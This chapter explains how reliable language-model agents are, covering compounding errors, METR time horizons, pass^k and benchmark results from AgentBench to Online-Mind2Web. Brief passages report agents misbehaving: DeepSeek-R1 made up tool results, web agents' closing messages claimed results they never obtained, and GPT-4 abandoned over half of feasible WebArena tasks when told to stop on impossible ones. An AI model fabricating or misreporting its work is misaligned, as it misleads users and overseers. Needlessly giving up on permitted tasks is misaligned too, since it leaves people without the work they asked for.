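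Training can also replace examples of reasoning in the prompt. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the right format. Its prompt specified a layout for the reasoning but did not need worked solutions. The resulting text was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so the developers began training the main model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

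Learning to reason does not automatically make a model good at using tools. When Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could call tools with the right details, GPT-4o scored 89% and DeepSeek-R1 only 16%. They found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to make up results when it had no real ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, in its reasoning mode, also scored exactly 16%, and neither model improved when it could reflect on its mistakes and try again. These results are odd enough to suggest a problem with the test set-up or the output format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, scored 86%.

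Sarukkai and colleagues compared putting an agent's collected runs in the prompt with using them to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini. Both methods raised the success rate. Fine-tuning raised it more on ALFWorld (23 percentage points, compared with 20 for prompting) and Wordcraft (19 compared with 14), but less on database queries (4 compared with 7).

Models therefore depend less on exemplars for common formats and familiar kinds of reasoning, but they now depend partly on their training data instead. Du and colleagues' small model, for example, did well on ALFWorld only after training on the same kinds of chores as those in the test. It is less clear how much exemplar dependence has shrunk for unfamiliar tasks, because none of these studies gave a current model mismatched exemplars together with a full list of commands. Written instructions can still make a large difference on tasks that training hasn't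 covered, as OpenClaw's results with and without a suitable skill show. Users can check whether a skill or exemplar fits their task, but they usually can't check a commercial model's training data in the same way.

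## How errors add up over many steps

An agent with a well-matched exemplar or skill still makes mistakes, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. The simplest model of this assumes that a task has $n$ steps, that the agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$ whatever happened before, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance of completing the whole task is

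$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

Setting this to one half gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | about 0% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

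For a typical Manus task of about 50 tool calls, 99% reliability per call would mean a success rate of 61%.

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can handle tasks ten times as long with the same 50% chance of success. The improvement looks much smaller on a short test. Over 10 steps, going from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step raises the score by only nine points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

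### Catching and repairing mistakes

The basic model underestimates how often most agents succeed, because many mistakes do no lasting damage. For example, the ReAct agent in the knife game looked in many wrong places before finishing the task.

Suppose the agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes. A step then goes wrong for good only if the agent makes a mistake and misses it, so the effective reliability is

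$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1 - (1-p)(1-r).$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.9$, this gives 0.999. Catching nine mistakes in ten raises the success rate on 100 steps from 37% to 90%, the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes.

This assumes that checking does no harm. If the agent also spoils a share $f$ of its correct steps by "repairing" them, the effective reliability becomes $p(1-f) + (1-p)r$. With $f$ at 1%, the result is 0.989, slightly worse than not checking. False alarms can be far more common than that. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to the Game of 24, it rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. A reliable outside check, such as a software test, avoids most of this problem.

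Whether an agent can recover from an error also depends on the step. An agent that opens the wrong drawer can open another, but a purchase in WebShop is final. A user with limited time to supervise would do better to check the irreversible steps than to spread checks evenly across all of them.

### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes are independent. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge a long task required, so that failures would come from carrying out the plan rather than working out what to do. The models became more likely to make a mistake when the record contained their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and found that the length of the record alone did not explain it.

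Larger models were still prone to self-conditioning. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect and allowed models to carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. This is one reason to expect reasoning models to do better as agents than the models of 2022 and 2023.

Self-conditioning would make no difference to the success rate in the basic model, where the first mistake ruins the task, but it matters when the agent can recover. For example, the agent that has a 1% error rate and repairs 90% of its mistakes succeeds on 90% of 100-step tasks. If its error rate rises permanently to 5% after its first mistake, even a repaired one, its success rate falls to 80%. If the error rate rises to 20%, the success rate falls to 58%. AutoGPT's loops may be an extreme case, in which the record makes the same mistake almost certain to recur.

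Ji's advice to leave failed actions in the record may still be sound when an error message marks them as failures. But an agent can treat an unnoticed mistake as an example to follow, as Xiong and colleagues' driving agent apparently did.

### METR's time horizons

Step counts are an awkward measure of real tasks, because one agent may write a program in a single action and another in thirty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time.

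METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then chooses a scaffold for each model, sometimes ReAct, and runs the agent six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve of the form

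$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives most of the figures below. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January estimates are not exact.)

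| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement rather than a checkable answer.

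The trend is more certain than any single horizon. The test version METR introduced in January had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

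The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AIs on METR's tasks and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. If each minute of human work added the same risk, the 30-minute tasks should have been much harder.

Longer tasks are usually also more difficult, so it is hard to tell whether length or difficulty causes an agent to fail. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *AgentCE-Bench*. Agents filled gaps in a timetable or travel plan. More gaps made the task longer, and more decoys (options that suited one gap but broke a rule for the whole plan) made it harder. Scores fell as either number rose. But the steps were still not independent, because the extra gaps had to satisfy the same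 overall rules, so a bad choice early on could make a later gap impossible to fill.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the basic model to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute of human work, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

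$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, or about 39 minutes for this agent. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to take under two minutes.

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. As Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts, Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which one can write as

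$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

A constant failure rate corresponds to $\kappa = 1$, and a smaller $\kappa$ to a rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

| Task length | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 0.7$ | $\kappa = 0.37$ |
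|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| The horizon itself | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

Zhao objects that such curves can't show what happens within a task, because they combine different tasks. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The average success rate is 58% at one hour, 45% at two, 36% at four and 25% at eight. The risk of failure is constant within each kind of task. But if the averages are read as the progress of a single task, the risk seems high in the first hour and much lower later, because the successes on longer tasks are almost all on easy ones.

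Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at a one-hour task four times in a row as at a four-hour task once. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, and therefore for the average, provided that long tasks include the same mix of easy and hard ones as short tasks do. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

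However, this conclusion holds only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple calculations, in which each result fed into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to produce either 24 or 48 results, and the first 24 were identical in both versions. It attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got all of the first 24 results right in 697 of the 800 short runs, but in only 573 of the 800 long ones. The corresponding gap for gpt-oss-20b, between chains of 48 and 96, was 31.5 percentage points.

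Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt rather than from the request for more results. Mistakes also became more frequent as the long runs went on. If they had been no more frequent in the second half of the chain than in the first, the share of runs with all 48 results right would have been about 50 percentage points higher.

These models wrote one long answer instead of acting in a loop, so these effects may differ in size for agents. But an agent's prompt also grows as it works, which gives some reason to expect a similar problem. Ord's half-life remains a useful rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's measured horizon, but it is a poor guide to very short or very long ones. METR's data are not enough to establish how the risk changes during a task.

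Estimates of high reliability are particularly uncertain. METR (2026) judged that noise in the human times might make its 50% horizons for leading models about 30% too long and its 80% horizons about 20% too short, with wide margins on both. The gap between measured horizons and performance on real work may be much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, which come to about 12 and 9 minutes by Naam's ratios. The extrapolation uses a separate index of AI capability, not direct measurements by METR, and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a fifth of requests at every length are impossible, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80% success at any length.

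### Succeeding every time

An agent that someone uses every day has to succeed repeatedly, which is what pass^k (the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed) measures. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, after finding that GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks and was even less likely to solve one eight times in a row. If the agent has a chance $q_i$ of solving task $i$ and the attempts are independent, then for $N$ tasks

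$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^k.$$

The average success rate doesn't determine this number. All three agents below succeed on 80% of attempts.

| How the failures are distributed | At least one success in 8 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has an 80% chance | Over 99.9% | 17% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, 20% never do | 80% | 80% |
| Half always succeed, half have a 60% chance | Over 99.9% | 51% |

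In the first row, $0.8^8 = 0.17$. That agent can do every task but can't be trusted to do any of them unattended. Retrying helps if someone can recognise a good result. Retrying doesn't help the second agent, but a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the time horizon METR had measured for it at that point. The agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, it would solve 34% of all the tasks six times in a row. If it had an even chance on every task, the figure would be under 2%. According to Zhao, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's wider data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60%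 expected if the runs were independent.

A demonstration usually shows one run, and one success rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. Eight successes in a row on the same task rule out rates below 69%, and showing that an agent is at least 99% reliable takes 299 in a row. These figures assume that nobody chose which runs to show. An agent that succeeds a fifth of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and its makers may post only that one.

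Even a randomly chosen run would not distinguish the three agents in the table, since each would succeed 80% of the time. Telling them apart takes repeated runs on many tasks.

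## Independent tests on realistic tasks

From 2023, researchers built larger tests from tasks people do at work or online, and used them to compare agents that others had designed. The first prompted agents scored far below people. Most of the later scores come from models released by mid-2025, so agents in late 2026 can do at least this well.

### AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 models in eight environments. These included ALFWorld, WebShop, a Linux terminal, a database, a card game and a large store of linked facts, which the agent had to search to answer questions such as which instruments Nobel Prize winners from Minnesota play. Every model used the same simple scaffold, with a thought before each action and one attempt per task, so differences in score come from the models.

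The environments measure success in different ways, such as success rates and points in a game. To combine them, Liu and colleagues divided a model's score $s_e$ in each environment by the average model's score $\bar{s}_e$, and took the mean:

$$\text{overall score} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{e=1}^{8} \frac{s_e}{\bar{s}_e}.$$

GPT-4 came first with a score of 4.01, ahead of Claude 3 Opus with 3.11 and GPT-3.5 with 2.32. Open models averaged 0.51. GPT-4 scored four times the overall average, but that average was low. The average model solved only 13% of the ALFWorld games and 11% of the terminal tasks. Liu and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 was not yet a practically usable agent. Models often broke the required format, chose actions that didn't exist, or repeated themselves until they ran out of turns.

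An overall score of this kind depends on which models are in the average, so it can't show how close an agent is to human performance. The component scores are more informative. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 with a tuned scaffold has since nearly closed the gap.

### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a tool for managing a shop, along with a map and a copy of Wikipedia. One task is to find Pittsburgh's art museums, plan an efficient route between them and write it into a project's description file. If the task is a question, the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one, using GPT-4 if the wording can vary. For other tasks, a program inspects the site's database or pages, so any way of reaching the right result counts.

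Five computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking an average of under two minutes per task. Half of their failures came from misreading the request or doing only part of it. The best prompted agent, GPT-4 given two examples and asked to write out its reasoning, completed 14.4%.

One sentence in the prompt had a surprisingly large effect. About 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible by design, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Without that sentence, its overall success rate rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, but it recognised only 44% of the impossible tasks instead of 78%. (An agent that called everything impossible would have scored 4.4%, not far below the 5.1% of a Google model in the same test.)

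The tasks come from 241 templates, so it is possible to check whether an agent that can do one task can also do variations of it. Of 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined, GPT-4 solved every variation of only four. However, some variations are much longer than others. Copying one software project takes a few clicks, which must be repeated many times to copy all of Facebook's projects.

The later improvement looks larger when humans judge the runs than when WebArena's official checker does. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, reprint results in which Claude 3.7 succeeded on 55.1% of WebArena runs according to human judges and 30.8% according to the checker. GPT-4o scored 42.3% and 25.6%, respectively. Claude had closed nearly two-thirds of the gap with the students by the human count, but only a quarter by the official one. The percentages fit a sample of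 78 tasks, so each has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Faults in the checker probably explain much of the difference between the counts.

### GAIA and AutoGPT

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) consists of 466 questions that are tedious for people but not conceptually hard. One is how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website (the answer is 90). A harder question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the smaller figure, find that astronaut's training group, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was. The checker accepts an answer only if it matches the stored one almost exactly.

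People answered 92% correctly, typically in 6 to 17 minutes per question. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists results on the questions whose answers are secret:

| Agent | Easiest questions | Middle level | Hardest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| FRIDAY with GPT-4 | 40.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 24.3% |

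AutoGPT's loop therefore added only one point to GPT-4's score by itself. Its 0.6% on the middle level is consistent with a single correct answer. GPT-4 with plugins did better, but a person chose suitable plugins for each question, while AutoGPT had to select its tools without help. Bias against AutoGPT probably doesn't explain its low score, since one of GAIA's six authors worked for AutoGPT.

By early 2025, the top agent in a table in *AutoAgent* (2025) had answered 63.6% of GAIA's practice questions correctly, and 42.3% of the hardest ones. The answers to these questions are public, so developers could have tuned their agents to them. But tuning alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large, from 5% to over 60% in less than two years. The checker can reject a correct answer for its wording, so the remaining gap between agents and people looks slightly larger than it is.

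### Customer service under written rules

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help the customer while following the company's written rules. Yao and colleagues created one version for a shop and one for an airline. A shop customer may exchange a water bottle for another size or colour, but not for a different kind of product. The airline's rules are more complicated. For example, baggage allowances depend on both cabin class and membership tier.

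The shop version has 115 tasks and the airline version 50, and *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that each task has only one correct outcome under the rules. A program can therefore check the result. According to *CAST* (2026), the shop's database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's 15 tools can change it. An agent can fail by using the wrong tool or by agreeing to something the rules forbid.

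GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks in 2024. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to act, as in a technical support call. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, a Claude model, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini all scored about 74–79% on the shop tasks but only about 34–49% on the telecom tasks. The telecom tasks took 60 steps on average, more than twice as many as the shop tasks, so errors had more chances to add up. But guiding another person through a repair is also a different skill, and we can't tell from these scores how much each factor contributed to the drop. The scores are also averages, so they give little information about pass^k.

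### Twelve tasks in 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents on 12 tasks each and had people judge the results. Three agents used versions of GPT-4 and one used Claude. The tasks included finding a password in a file system, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server and obtaining a volunteer's login details by email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on the harder ones.

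They often wrote sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but couldn't deal with unexpected difficulties. In the email task, the main agent asked a helper agent to research the volunteer but left out that the volunteer was at Harvard. The helper researched someone else with the same name, and the main agent based its email on the result. The run lasted for more than a hundred actions. Agents also often failed to open accounts with online services. Refusals don't explain the failures, because the researchers overrode them to test what the agents could do. (They also intercepted the emails.)

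Each agent attempted each task once, so the study can't show how reliably an agent could repeat a success. Current agents would probably complete most of the tasks, given how far time horizons have risen since METR ran the study.

### From single tasks to combinations

Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent that can do two tasks separately can also do one after the other, in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*. They started from MiniWoB, a set of about 100 tiny web pages with one task each, such as ticking boxes, entering a password or closing a pop-up window. They made 50 longer tasks by joining two to eight instructions with "and then", and 30 of these joined only two. An agent had to complete every part to succeed, and each agent attempted each combination 100 times.

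The prompted agents used three existing scaffolds. RCI has the model criticise and revise its plan before acting. AdaPlanner has it write the plan as a short program and rewrite the remaining steps when something goes wrong. Synapse translates pages and instructions into a simpler form, using settings chosen separately for each MiniWoB task. All three normally relied on examples of single tasks. The trained agents were much smaller models, with up to 3 billion weights, that had learned from hundreds of thousands of recorded runs, none of them on combined tasks.

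| Agents | Single tasks | Combinations | Combinations with reversed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, average | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| RCI with GPT-3.5 | 90.6% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| RCI with GPT-4 | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| Trained, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| HTML-T5++, the best trained agent | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |

The prompted agents' success rate dropped further than compounding errors can explain. An agent that succeeds on 94% of single tasks should complete $0.94^2 = 88\%$ of two-part tasks and $0.94^8 = 61\%$ of eight-part tasks if the parts are independent. The trained agents came much closer to this kind of prediction. At 85.4% per part, they should have completed 73% of two-part tasks and 62% of three-part tasks, and they averaged 54.8% over all the combinations.

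Records of failed runs show that agents often skipped a step or mixed up parts of the task. Synapse with GPT-3.5, for example, was told to select an option called "yE" and then type "Juan" into a text field, but it typed both. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes, but sometimes failed on a detail such as a capital letter.

The reversed instructions described the same steps in a different order, such as "Select OkRi7, and click Submit, after clicking on the 'previous' button". This hurt the fine-tuned agents more than the prompted ones, and RCI with GPT-4 overtook the best fine-tuned agent. The fine-tuned agents had apparently learned to do the individual steps well but depended on the instructions being in order, whereas GPT-4 interpreted unfamiliar sentences better.

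Part of the prompted agents' drop in performance may reflect missing information, as in the ALFWorld tests with mismatched exemplars. Synapse's prompt covered only one part of each combination, and AdaPlanner had no exemplars for some combinations. RCI could be given exemplars for the first two parts, so it lacked them only for the later parts of longer combinations. Its results on 20 two-part tasks are therefore the comparison least affected by missing exemplars.

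| RCI's exemplars | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One set for each part | 46.9% | 71.5% |
| The exact combination | 56.8% | 82.9% |

HTML-T5++ scored 73.9% on the same tasks. Prompting GPT-4 with an exemplar for every part nearly matched training, and adding exemplars of the exact combination put it ahead. Those exemplars added 10 or 11 points, which is good evidence that performance depends on exemplars. But switching to the stronger model added about 25 points without requiring any new exemplars.

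Furuta and colleagues argue that a company can't prepare exemplars for every request its customers might make. The tasks in MiniWoB alone could be combined in twos or threes in over 185,000 ways. Training HTML-T5++, however, required 282,000 recorded runs, some of which the team collected with Synapse, a prompted agent. The researchers suggest using prompted agents to gather data in new areas and trained agents to do the work afterwards.

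They also tested a simple puzzle in which the model has to join the last letters of several words. A fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights, trained on up to eight words, solved 83% of puzzles with nine words but only 5% with twelve. A prompted model with 540 billion weights solved 8% of the nine-word puzzles and 1% of the twelve-word ones. Training extended the range a little, but it didn't produce a method that worked for every length.

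The study is not fully independent, since HTML-T5++ was the researchers' own agent. But they always gave the prompted agents suitable exemplars, which a real scaffold would first have to find. The models date from 2023, and the large gain from GPT-4 suggests that today's models' performance would drop far less on these combinations.

### Live websites

Some makers of web agents had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a test on live websites. Xue and colleagues doubted these figures and built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They ran six agents, and at least two people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%. One of these was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, and the other three did no better than it did.

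Part of the explanation is that WebVoyager's tasks were easy. A language model wrote many of them, and they covered only 15 sites. Xue and colleagues built a trivial agent that ran one Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample of their own tasks. WebVoyager's automatic judge also relied on the agent's closing message, which sometimes described results the agent never obtained.

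Operator completed 83% of the tasks that took a person five steps or fewer, and Claude completed 90%. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 32 percentage points lower for tasks of six to ten steps and another 15 points lower for longer ones. Over half of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, such as applying the wrong price range. It was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

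Live websites were still difficult for agents in spring 2026, as OpenClaw's results on ClawBench showed. ClawBench's tasks differ from those in Online-Mind2Web, so its lower scores don't mean that agents got worse.

### Stronger models or better scaffolds

A score that rises over two years usually reflects changes to both the model and the scaffold. A few comparisons change only, or almost only, one of them. The last row comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran two scaffolds with 12 models on Online-Mind2Web.

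| Test | Kept the same | Changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | GPT-4 | AutoGPT to FRIDAY | 5.0% to 24.3% |
| WebArena | Prompt with thoughts | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 6.2% to 14.4% |
| WebArena | GPT-3.5 | Thoughts added | 6.4% to 8.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Claude Computer Use | Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 | 29.0% to 56.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4 | SeeAct to Browser Use | 36.7% to 40.0% |

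In 2023, a scaffold with suitable tools could multiply GPT-4's score on GAIA. On live sites in 2025, the choice between two established scaffolds mattered much less than the choice of model. Browser Use gained ten tasks out of 300, which could be chance, and raised the cost from about $0.82 to $5.26 per task. GPT-5 with the older SeeAct scaffold had the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, scoring 42.3% at $0.57 per task. Scaffolds can still matter a lot on other tasks, as Devstral-2's results on software issues showed.

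### What the tests leave out

People often ask for things without saying exactly what they want, but test designers need tasks with a clear right answer. Xue and colleagues removed ambiguous tasks, and GAIA's designers wrote questions with only one correct answer. Neither test gives an agent credit for noticing that a request is unclear and asking about it. τ-bench comes closer to normal use because the agent can question the customer. *CAST* describes a version with 218 tasks in which the customers' behaviour also varies.

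Websites also change. WebArena resets its copies of websites to the same starting state before each test, which makes comparisons fair but leaves out such changes. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They left out sites with strong protection against bots, though a real user's agent would sometimes have to deal with them.

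Finally, mistakes in these tests have no lasting consequences. GAIA's tasks don't require the agent to book, post or upload anything, and resetting WebArena erases a wrong purchase. The scoring usually treats all failures alike, so an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck gets the same zero as one that cancels the wrong customer's order. A company choosing between two agents with equal scores would need to know how each one tends to fail.

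## Re-analyses of published agent scores

Agents with equal scores can also differ greatly in cost. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues re-ran several published coding agents, recorded their costs, and compared them with simple methods that do little more than ask the model again. The elaborate agents were no more accurate than the best simple methods, and one agent cost over fifty times as much.

### Three coding agents and three simple baselines

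The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests, which an agent can run on its code before submitting it. Further tests then determine the score. Kapoor and colleagues chose three agents with high reported scores and public code:

- Reflexion has the model write a critique of its failed code and then try again.
- LDB has a model debug the failed code by checking it step by step as it runs.
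- LATS searches a tree of alternative programs, much as Tree of Thoughts searches partial solutions.

They compared these with three simple baselines, each of which stops as soon as the code passes the example tests:

- Retry gives the model the same prompt up to five times. The answers can differ even with random sampling switched off.
- Warming does the same but gradually makes the model's choice of words more random.
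- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

| Agent | Average of five runs | Lowest and highest run | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | 72.0–76.2% | $0.05 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9% | $0.63 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
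| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |

Reflexion had a reported accuracy of 91% but averaged 87.8% in the re-analysis, slightly below GPT-4 alone. LDB with GPT-4 scored highest, but it beat warming by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than one problem. Researchers had credited planning, reflection and debugging for the results of such agents without testing how well plain retrying would do. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether these techniques help with writing code.

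Reflexion and LATS may have done worse than GPT-4 alone because they also had the model write its own tests. A wrong test can make an agent throw away correct code, much as GPT-4 rejected many of its own correct answers to the Game of 24.

HumanEval suits retrying unusually well because an agent can use the example tests to decide when to stop, whereas a customer-service agent has no such signal. GPT-4 alone also left only about 17 problems unsolved, so even an excellent technique could raise the score only slightly. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reflection might help on harder programming tasks, such as SWE-bench's.

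They also repeated the experiment with GPT versions from June 2023, to check whether the newer models had seen the problems in training. The pattern was the same. Warming solved 90.6% of the problems for $3.88 and LDB 91.2% for $9.31, while Reflexion solved 80.2% for $8.29 and LATS 83.5% for $360.

### The accuracy-cost frontier

A cost-controlled comparison plots each agent's accuracy against its cost. The best agents form a frontier, meaning that no other agent, and no mixture of agents, is both cheaper and more accurate. Mixtures count because a user can send a random share $q$ of the problems to agent A and the rest to agent B, which gives

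$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_A + (1-q)\,a_B, \qquad \text{cost} = q\,c_A + (1-q)\,c_B.$$

Take LDB with GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging, which solved 91.0% for $2.19. It is cheaper than warming and more accurate than escalation, so it looks like a sensible compromise. But suppose that a user sends 88% of the problems to warming and 12% to escalation. The cost is 0.88 × $2.45 + 0.12 × $0.27 = $2.19, and the expected accuracy is 0.88 × 93.2% + 0.12 × 85.0% = 92.2%. The mixture solves about two more problems for the same money, so LDB lies below the frontier. (Two problems is within the variation between LDB's own runs, so this doesn't prove that LDB is worse.)

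Exemplars affect cost too, because the user pays for them again with every call. Kapoor and colleagues ran an automatic search for short sets of exemplars that kept an agent accurate at finding the Wikipedia passages needed for HotpotQA questions. With GPT-3.5, the agent found all the passages for 50.9% of questions, compared with 47.0% for a standard set of up to eight exemplars, at less than half the cost per question. With Llama-3-70B, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 60.1% and cost fell by about two-fifths. The search cost a few dollars, which the savings repaid after about 1,350 questions. Removing all the exemplars reduced the cost further but lowered Llama's accuracy to 52.7%.

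Benchmarks can also give misleading cost estimates. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels, with all the questions about a book submitted together. In this setup, looking up relevant passages costs half as much as having the model read the entire book. Real readers tend to ask one question at a time, which makes the lookup method over 20 times cheaper, with about the same accuracy.

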